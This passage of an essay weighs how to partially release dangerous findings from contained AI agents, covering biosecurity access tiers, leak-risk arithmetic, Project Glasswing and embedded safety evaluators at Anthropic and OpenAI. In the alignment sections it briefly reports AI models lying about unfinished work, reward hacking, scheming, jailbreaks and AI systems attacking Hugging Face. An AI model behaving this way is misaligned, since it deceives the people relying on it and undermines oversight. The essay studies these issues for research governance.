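A non-profit such as IBBIS would be especially useful if the finding came from a company's own contained agent, because a company that decided who could see the results would be choosing its own critics. Paul Keim suggested an independent third party for the botulinum data for similar reasons. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for restricting alignment research, in which the members of a committee sign each decision and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. If someone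 contests the decision, a second committee reviews it, and at least half its members must be new to the case.

IBBIS makes approved users sign agreements that include a promise of secrecy. *BioDisclose* (2026), which presents a test of how AI models handle dangerous biomedical questions, describes plans for similar terms for its riskiest material. Users would get only the part they need, and could not pass it on or use it to make a model more capable. Researchers who receive controlled data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) may also have to report incidents and return or destroy the data, according to Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data*.

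These promises are hard to enforce because nobody can watch what a recipient does with a downloaded file. Some medical databases avoid the problem by keeping the data on their own machines. N3C's *Getting & Managing Data Access* describes this arrangement for a large American collection of COVID patient records. Each approval covers one person and one project, researchers must report a leak within two working days, and their results go through a formal review before they can take them out. These restrictions are much like those on a contained agent. A company could let vetted researchers study an agent's dangerous finding in the same way, and check whatever they wanted to take with them.

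That would protect a large dataset much better than a simple idea. Nobody can memorise 76,000 protein sequences, but a researcher who reads that a program mishandles long file names will remember it afterwards.

Access also has to end at some point. FITBIR's *Access Data*, the instructions for a database of brain injury research, says approval takes about ten working days and lasts a year, after which users have to renew it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the Paraphrase scheme indefinitely. The arrangement includes provisions for making the data public if the risk subsides and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Cancelling someone's approval stops new downloads but does not remove the copies they already have.

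### Sharing a finding or the model behind it

A company can't take back a report about a software flaw once it has sent it out, but the report describes only that flaw. A model that finds flaws can keep finding new ones, including some its owner would never have disclosed. An owner who runs the model on company servers can see what people ask it and cut off their access, but loses that control if people can download the model.

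For this reason, most proposals for sharing dangerous models involve online services. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that researchers use AI systems for sensitive science only through monitored services, which would be open to trusted academic and government institutions after strict identity checks.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan, access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview. Since these partners use the model to make their own findings, Anthropic also needed rules about what they could do with those findings. At first the partners had to keep them inside the programme. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the partners had pushed for this because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them if their involvement became public.

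Many organisations use the same software, but under the original rule, a large bank that found a flaw in a program could protect itself and not warn a smaller bank that used the same program. In May 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. His letter did not prompt the change, since Anthropic had started telling partners about looser rules the week before, but others had already been making the same complaint. Anthropic said it loosened the rules because the programme had matured.

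Project Glasswing partners may now share findings, tools and code. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists regulators, open-source maintainers, the media, the public and security teams at other companies among the permitted recipients. Partners must still allow reasonable time for patches and leave out details that attackers could use.

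The partners' worries were reasonable, but they didn't require such a broad rule. Anthropic could have kept the list of partners and any flaws in their private systems secret, and still let partners warn others about flaws in shared software. Nobody inside the programme had much reason to ask for a narrower rule, because it would have helped only people outside.

### Levels for data and tools

The Paraphrase team spent well over a year deciding how to release one study. A reviewer with hundreds of AI-written papers needs a faster method, such as a standard set of levels with known checks at each one. Two proposals offer this for biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) covers newly created data about pathogens. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report NTI published in January, covers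 AI tools.

Bloomfield and colleagues set the level of a dataset by what an AI model could learn from it.

| Biosecurity data level | What a model could learn | Access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biology | Open | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General features of viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed | Logs, download limits, alerts for odd behaviour |
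| 2 | How certain animal viruses behave and move between species | Accredited users | Also physical security keys and hidden watermarks |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread and cause disease | Approved uses | Also a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening beforehand | Also facial recognition and fuller records |

At the top two levels, researchers would normally run their programs where the data is held and take out only results that have been checked, as they do with the COVID records.

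Carter and Butchello assign each tool a level based on how much it could help someone cause harm. A tool may belong at a higher level if its developers used new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works for many kinds of organism. The checks then depend on whether the user downloads the tool or uses it through an online service.

| NTI risk level | Checks before a download | Checks for online use |
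|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | None | None |
| 2, low | Contact details and affiliation | None |
| 3, medium | Also identity, scientific background and a reason | Contact details and affiliation |
| 4, high | Also documents for a specific project | Also identity, scientific background and a reason |

Running a tool as an online service reduces the checks by one level, because the developer can still monitor its use. Bloomfield and colleagues do not reduce checks in this way, but their secure environments serve much the same purpose for data.

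Both proposals check who the user is more than what they do with their access, and in biology there is a good argument for this. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that filtering a biological AI tool's output can't work well because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. They propose three tiers of customer checks, modelled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering.

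The levels are less certain than the tables suggest. Bloomfield and colleagues call their scheme a set of hypotheses. They assume that data about what viruses do is more dangerous than plain genetic sequences, but acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses thrive. If this works generally, a model could learn from level 1 data some of what the scheme reserves for level 3. Carter and Butchello admit that many developers lack the expertise for a proper risk assessment and will have to rely on examples and judgement.

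Neither scheme has a level for written explanations, which may be the most dangerous part of an agent's paper. A reviewer could use the first table for the agent's data and the second for any tool it built, but would have to decide separately how to handle the text.

Bloomfield and colleagues also want an independent board to write the rules, a guaranteed time limit for decisions and a right of appeal. They point to NIH committees that can take months to consider requests for genetic data, and to scientists' complaints that some decisions seem arbitrary. They would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing matters most. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously.

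Limiting access to vetted researchers is rare so far. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions, notes that neighbouring fields already check users' affiliations but that nobody has done so systematically for AI biosecurity. There are individual cases. For example, Biohub, a research organisation with its own AI tools for biology, lets scientists apply to use restricted keywords and sequences. Its *Request for Research Access* warns that a review may take up to 30 days.

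### The risk from each extra recipient

Checks on applicants can keep out dangerous strangers, but approved people can also leak. An employee might sell a copy, or a hacker might steal a researcher's password. If each of n recipients leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, this is 39% for 50 recipients, about the number of organisations in Glasswing, and 78% for 150.

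Extra recipients are also likely to add less value than the first few. Take the earlier invented output, with a value of 100 and a hazard of 300, and suppose a leak does all 300 units of harm. The first ten recipients, who can build a defence, recover 60 units of value. Forty more recover another 10 units between them, and a hundred more recover another 5.

| Recipients | Value recovered | Worth if p = 1% | Worth if p = 0.1% |
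|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | +31 | +57 |
| 50 | 70 | −48 | +55 |
| 150 | 75 | −159 | +33 |

The first row at 1% is close to the +30 that vetted access scored in the original example. Releasing to 50 recipients at the same risk is worse than telling nobody. If each recipient is ten times more careful, releasing to 50 is almost as good as releasing to ten.

Giving material to an organisation may expose it to many employees, each of whom could leak it. If 50 organisations each show it to 20 people, and each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. The risk also grows with time. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the material per year, the chance of at least one leak among ten recipients over ten years is also 63%. This is a problem for any scheme that runs indefinitely, although a leak does less harm once defenders have caught up.

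The formula can also exaggerate the risk. If all 50 recipients store the material with the same cloud company, and a 1% chance of a break-in there is the only real danger, the total risk is 1% instead of 39%. Recipients also differ in how careful they are. If 49 each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one has a 20% chance, the total risk is 24%. Without that one recipient it falls to 5%, so identifying and excluding the careless recipient reduces the risk more than having the other 49 sign a longer agreement.

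Bloomfield and colleagues describe several ways to make leaks and theft less likely. Requiring a physical key to log in makes a stolen password useless on its own. Software can raise an alert when someone logs in from an unexpected country, or downloads far more than usual in the week before leaving a job. The data's owner can hide a different mark in each recipient's copy to trace a leaked copy to its source, or add fake records that no honest project would need. Each method has weaknesses. A thief may be able to erase a mark or plant one to blame somebody else, and an honest researcher may use a fake record by accident.

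These methods work best against outsiders with stolen accounts and people who copy in bulk, and much less well against an approved scientist who works normally for two years and then misuses what they learned.

### Who gets left out

Admitting only famous universities and large companies excludes many honest people, though it is an easy way to make a scheme look safe. Carter and Butchello report that the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer ones and over researchers in poorer countries. Lead researchers from outside the NIH who apply to dbGaP, an American database of genetic studies, are expected to have a tenure-track or similarly senior post. A good scientist at a small clinic could fail that test and still pose no danger.

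Strict checks also mostly turn away honest people. Diggans told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins. If one applicant in 10,000 is dangerous and a check wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants, it will refuse about 500 honest people for each dangerous one, even if no dangerous applicant gets through. That may be worth it for material that could help start a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for most of what an agent produces.

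Carter and Butchello mainly propose offering more access through online services. Small teams then don't need their own powerful computers, and the host can handle security, which also addresses the problem of careless recipients. One interviewee wanted a human, rather than automated checks, to assess the information users provide. Another participant in their project stressed that access should be free or cheap for all legitimate users. But foreign scientists may not trust a service run by the US government, and some scientists fear that identifying themselves could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation because of what they study.

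Someone also has to pay for the service. Carter and Butchello describe an unnamed small organisation whose data were very similar to the Paraphrase team's, and whose main difficulty was finding staff time and money for legal fees. Microsoft's endowment solved this problem for IBBIS, but few university laboratories have such a sponsor. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by an academic who serves on promotion committees, adds that universities reward researchers for releasing code and models openly, and that most committees would give little credit for a restricted release. A young researcher who builds a risky tool therefore has a career reason to publish all of it.

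Many people can benefit from a finding without seeing it. A hospital in a poor country needs DNA makers to use the updated screening software, but it doesn't need a list of redesigned toxins. The Paraphrase team sent the updates to the whole consortium and kept the sensitive data to itself, so the protection spread much further than the finding. It still didn't reach everyone, since the consortium's members come from only ten countries.

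Glasswing does worse on this measure. According to The Next Web, critics object that 40 to 50 organisations learn what the model can find before everyone else does. The new rules let those organisations decide what to pass on and to whom. Quartz reports that community and regional banks in the United States have been getting findings from the large banks in the programme, but a small bank in another country may not have a partner that shares findings with it.

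*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* acknowledges the arguments that restricted access concentrates power and that wider access might produce countermeasures sooner. These are more serious objections to restricting models than to restricting findings. An organisation with early access to a powerful model can keep making discoveries that its competitors can't, whereas the advantage from one secret finding ends when it becomes public. People without access may therefore benefit more from a firm date for reviewing the secrecy than from a slightly longer list of approved researchers. Microsoft says the Paraphrase data can become public when the risk subsides, but has not given a date for reviewing the risk.

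## What partial release recovers for alignment research

Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. A contained agent could do a lot of it, because many of the experiments involve only other AI models and need no laboratory. The agent will usually produce evidence that a model misbehaves, a method for training or inspecting models, or a theoretical result, and partial release works quite differently for each.

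### Evidence, methods and theory

Suppose an agent gives a new model 10,000 office tasks and finds that it lies about unfinished work in 3% of them. Users and regulators mainly need to know the rate and the circumstances, which a summary can give them. The model's developer needs the transcripts to fix the problem, and other researchers need the prompts to check that the test was fair. Redaction works well here because a reviewer can remove the few transcripts with dangerous content and keep the rest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, removed material from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to Lucas Sato, the cuts covered details of a checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report, and none of them affected the conclusions.

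An embargo makes sense for some of this evidence. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A problem counts as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific fix is feasible. Transluce warns developers about these vulnerabilities before publishing. They can include universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. Most misbehaviour is a behavioural flaw. There is less reason to delay reporting that a model flatters or misleads people, because no quick fix is coming and people are already using it.

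Methods are harder to redact because people need the code and exact settings to use them. This applies both to methods that change how developers train a model and to interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside it. A redacted paper without the code and settings offers only an idea. Vetted access keeps a method useful because the approved readers get all of it.

A theoretical result, such as a proof that some kinds of training favour models that seek reward, consists almost entirely of its argument, so a summary leaves readers with a claim they can't check. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a formal version is correct, but readers couldn't question the assumptions, where theories about AI are most likely to go wrong. An embargo eventually releases the whole argument, but there is rarely a countermeasure to wait for. Full release is normally best, perhaps after outside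 specialists have had a few weeks to read the draft.

### Alignment research by AI agents so far

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives more detail on the Claude agents that found ways to reduce deception. The agents worked on one alignment failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They competed against 28 human researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents tried changes and built on those that raised the score, and after six hours they beat the best human ideas on average.

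The comparison between the agents and the humans was uneven, since each human got one attempt and the agents could keep trying. A method that an agent picks for its high score may also work better on the benchmark than on the real problem. But the code and benchmarks are public, so anyone with enough computing power can try the methods on a test the agents never saw. If only a summary of the agents' win had been released, outsiders would not have known about the unequal number of attempts and could not have checked whether the methods work beyond the benchmark.

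The Claude agents did no better when they started from human ideas. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), by contrast, found that humans still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. The tasks probably explain the difference. The Claude agents had a known failure to reduce and a score to raise, whereas the agents in the later study were helping to create benchmarks, so somebody first had to decide what was worth measuring. The later study also found that research agents weren't good enough at locating reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a good score without doing the job.

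AI agents have also helped to produce evidence of misbehaviour. In July 2026, AI systems run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, who found the agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators could see the underlying records, which made these problems much easier to notice than they would have been from the agents' conclusions alone.

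None of these projects set out to test containment.

### Does the value disappear with the details?

One argument against partial release is that alignment results need replication, especially when they are AI-written, and nobody can replicate a result without the details. On this view, a release that leaves out the details loses most of its value.

Alignment results from experiments need replication, rather than just the careful reading a proof needs, because small changes to a test can change what a model does. There are also many possible tests, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that no research team can explore all the useful ones alone.

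AI-written results probably need more checking too, given what happened in the Hugging Face investigation and the errors that surfaced after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. An AI might also have deliberately produced a wrong result. But an agent's experiment is often easier to repeat than a person's. The agent works by running programs, so its code and log can record nearly everything it did, while a human team may rely on habits that nobody writes down. Each check should therefore take less work, provided the reviewer releases the code and the log.

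The last step of the argument is the weakest, because the details have to reach some checkers but not everyone. If each checker has a 30% chance of finding a particular mistake, the formula used earlier for leaks gives a 66% chance that at least one of three checkers finds it, and a 97% chance with ten. The first few checkers therefore recover most of the benefit. But this calculation assumes that the checkers are independent. If they all use the same AI model for the analysis, and that model misses a fifth of the mistakes no matter who runs it, ten checkers will find about 78%. Ten approved researchers from similar organisations, with similar tools, will therefore find fewer mistakes than ten independent checkers would.

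The replication argument works well against releasing only a summary, but much less well against giving vetted readers access, as long as those readers are free to say what they find.

### Is full release usually safe?

Alignment papers seldom contain instructions for mass harm, so reviewers could perhaps publish most of them in full. Some do contain dangerous material, such as working jailbreaks or transcripts in which a model explains how to make a weapon, but a reviewer can usually remove it without damaging the rest of the paper.

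A paper without dangerous instructions can still make AI models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, grew largely out of alignment work. It then helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. *Aligning Autoresearch* describes training recipes meant to produce research agents that are both better aligned and more capable. Alignment and capability often improve together, because a model that can identify what people want is a better product. People who think AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up have a reason to count these capability gains as a hazard.

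Limiting who can read a paper, the usual remedy for a hazard, fails here because the leading developers would still have access, and they are the companies that would use the method to speed up AI development. The limit protects against criminals, but they may not be the main source of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a safety benefit of 100 and does 40 units of harm by speeding up AI development. Full release then has a net benefit of 60. Sharing the method with only the leading developers might recover 80 of the safety benefit but still allow perhaps 35 units of harm, leaving a net benefit of 45, which is worse than publishing.

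A reviewer could ask whether a company with no interest in safety would adopt the method. Such a company would want a technique that makes a model follow instructions better, so releasing it has a downside, although the improvement in alignment would spread too. The company would have little use for a technique that only detects lying, so publishing it has almost no downside. I expect full release to be better for most methods and theories, with restrictions for the few that promise a large gain in capability and a small gain in safety.

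### Evaluators inside the companies

Information about how a company speeds up its own research is especially sensitive because rivals could use it immediately. It is better to share it with an organisation that can judge the risk but doesn't train competing models. Anthropic and OpenAI both began such arrangements in autumn 2026. Both use vetted access and redaction, and OpenAI's also includes a delay.

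Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company instead lets independent evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, with employee-level access and publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

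A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests whether models work against their developers) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the full terms of its agreement, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

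| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
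| What the company can redact | Narrowly defined material | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other publication terms | No veto over findings | Nothing based on staff conversations, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Can challenge them publicly | Can explain how they affect the conclusions | Can say if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

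The restriction on Transluce could keep the most important findings out of its public report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, the public wouldn't learn this from its report. But the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company would know.

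METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. This arrangement with Goodfire quickly gets information to the people who can use it, but it is closer to consulting than to outside review.

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles include time to fix problems before the findings are published. This is reasonable for a jailbreak, which attackers could use before it is fixed. But if an evaluator finds that the company's safety tests are poor, attackers can't exploit that finding, and a delay mainly spares the company embarrassment. METR had asked developers to allow timely publication.

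Evaluators' access is already in dispute. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of limiting the whole assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

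Apollo Research can at least report what it couldn't assess, a right that its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. If six specialists spend four months inside OpenAI and can't tell whether training encouraged a model to subvert its safeguards, readers should be less confident in any assurance the company gives on that point.

### What a heavily redacted report can still tell people

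METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had published it under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

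ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

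McCandlish's safety reason is serious, but it coincides exactly with Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't separate the two. METR can help with that. It compared the redacted and full versions of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk and judged the cuts justified on balance (METR, 2025). This gives readers who trust METR some reason to trust the redactions.

The 2026 cuts were probably a greater loss. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about it. Other specialists might have interpreted it differently. The report was still quite useful to legislators who wanted to know whether AI development was speeding up, but it contained very little to help researchers explain why.

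### Sharing only with other developers

Sharing an alignment training method with only the few companies that train the strongest AI models would plausibly recover most of the value of publishing it, because only those companies can apply it to the strongest models. Smaller developers would not get the method, even though their models may reach the same level within a year or so. Sharing only with these companies works much less well for evidence of misbehaviour, because the users and regulators who need the evidence would not see it.

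The argument also assumes that the developers can criticise each other well enough. They can do some of this. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. But a company judging a rival may gain from exaggerating a fault, or may keep quiet about a fault that its own models share.

Outside critics such as METR have made a difference, and sharing only with developers would have excluded them. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and expected the company to update the public version along the lines described in METR's revised review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August edition. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed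 the company's own early warning threshold.

The calculation about checkers suggests that adding even a few outside evaluators would fix much of this. The developers would get the method and the evaluators would look for mistakes, with a date set for wider publication.

### Before the next training run

An alignment method is most useful if developers have it before they train their next model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which many copies of one model work with human researchers to align its successor, which then helps to align the model after that. Each round ends with an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (secretly working against its developers). If a method arrives too late to use in one round, a less well aligned model may do the next round's research.

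Suppose another company will start training in 42 days and needs 14 of those days to test any new method. These numbers and the others in the table are invented, except for the 30 days, which is the longest review Biohub tells applicants to expect.

| Option | Days to arrive | Days to rebuild | Days to test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| Direct sharing under an agreement already signed | 3 | 0 | 14 | 17 |
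| Redacted paper without the code | 5 | 5 | 14 | 24 |
| Abstracted summary | 1 | 10 | 14 | 25 |
| Vetted access with a new application | 30 | 0 | 14 | 44 |
| 90-day embargo | 90 | 0 | 14 | 104 |

In this case, vetted access comes two days too late for the start, but only because the company applied after the method existed. Developers could sign agreements and approve named recipients months earlier. An embargo that lasts until a countermeasure is ready makes no sense for an alignment method, because the method is itself the countermeasure.

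The summary does surprisingly well. Ten days may be too long for a known problem like deception, since the Claude agents needed only about six hours to surpass the best human ideas. But those agents gained nothing from starting with human ideas, so a short summary might not help another company's agents much either. A summary would be more useful for a problem that nobody has defined yet, where working out what to measure is a large part of the work.

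Two weeks of testing by one company is not much for a method that will shape its next model. An evaluator already inside the company that made the discovery could start testing the day the agent finished. Confidentiality terms would probably stop that evaluator from passing the method to anyone else, so the company would have to send it to its competitors.
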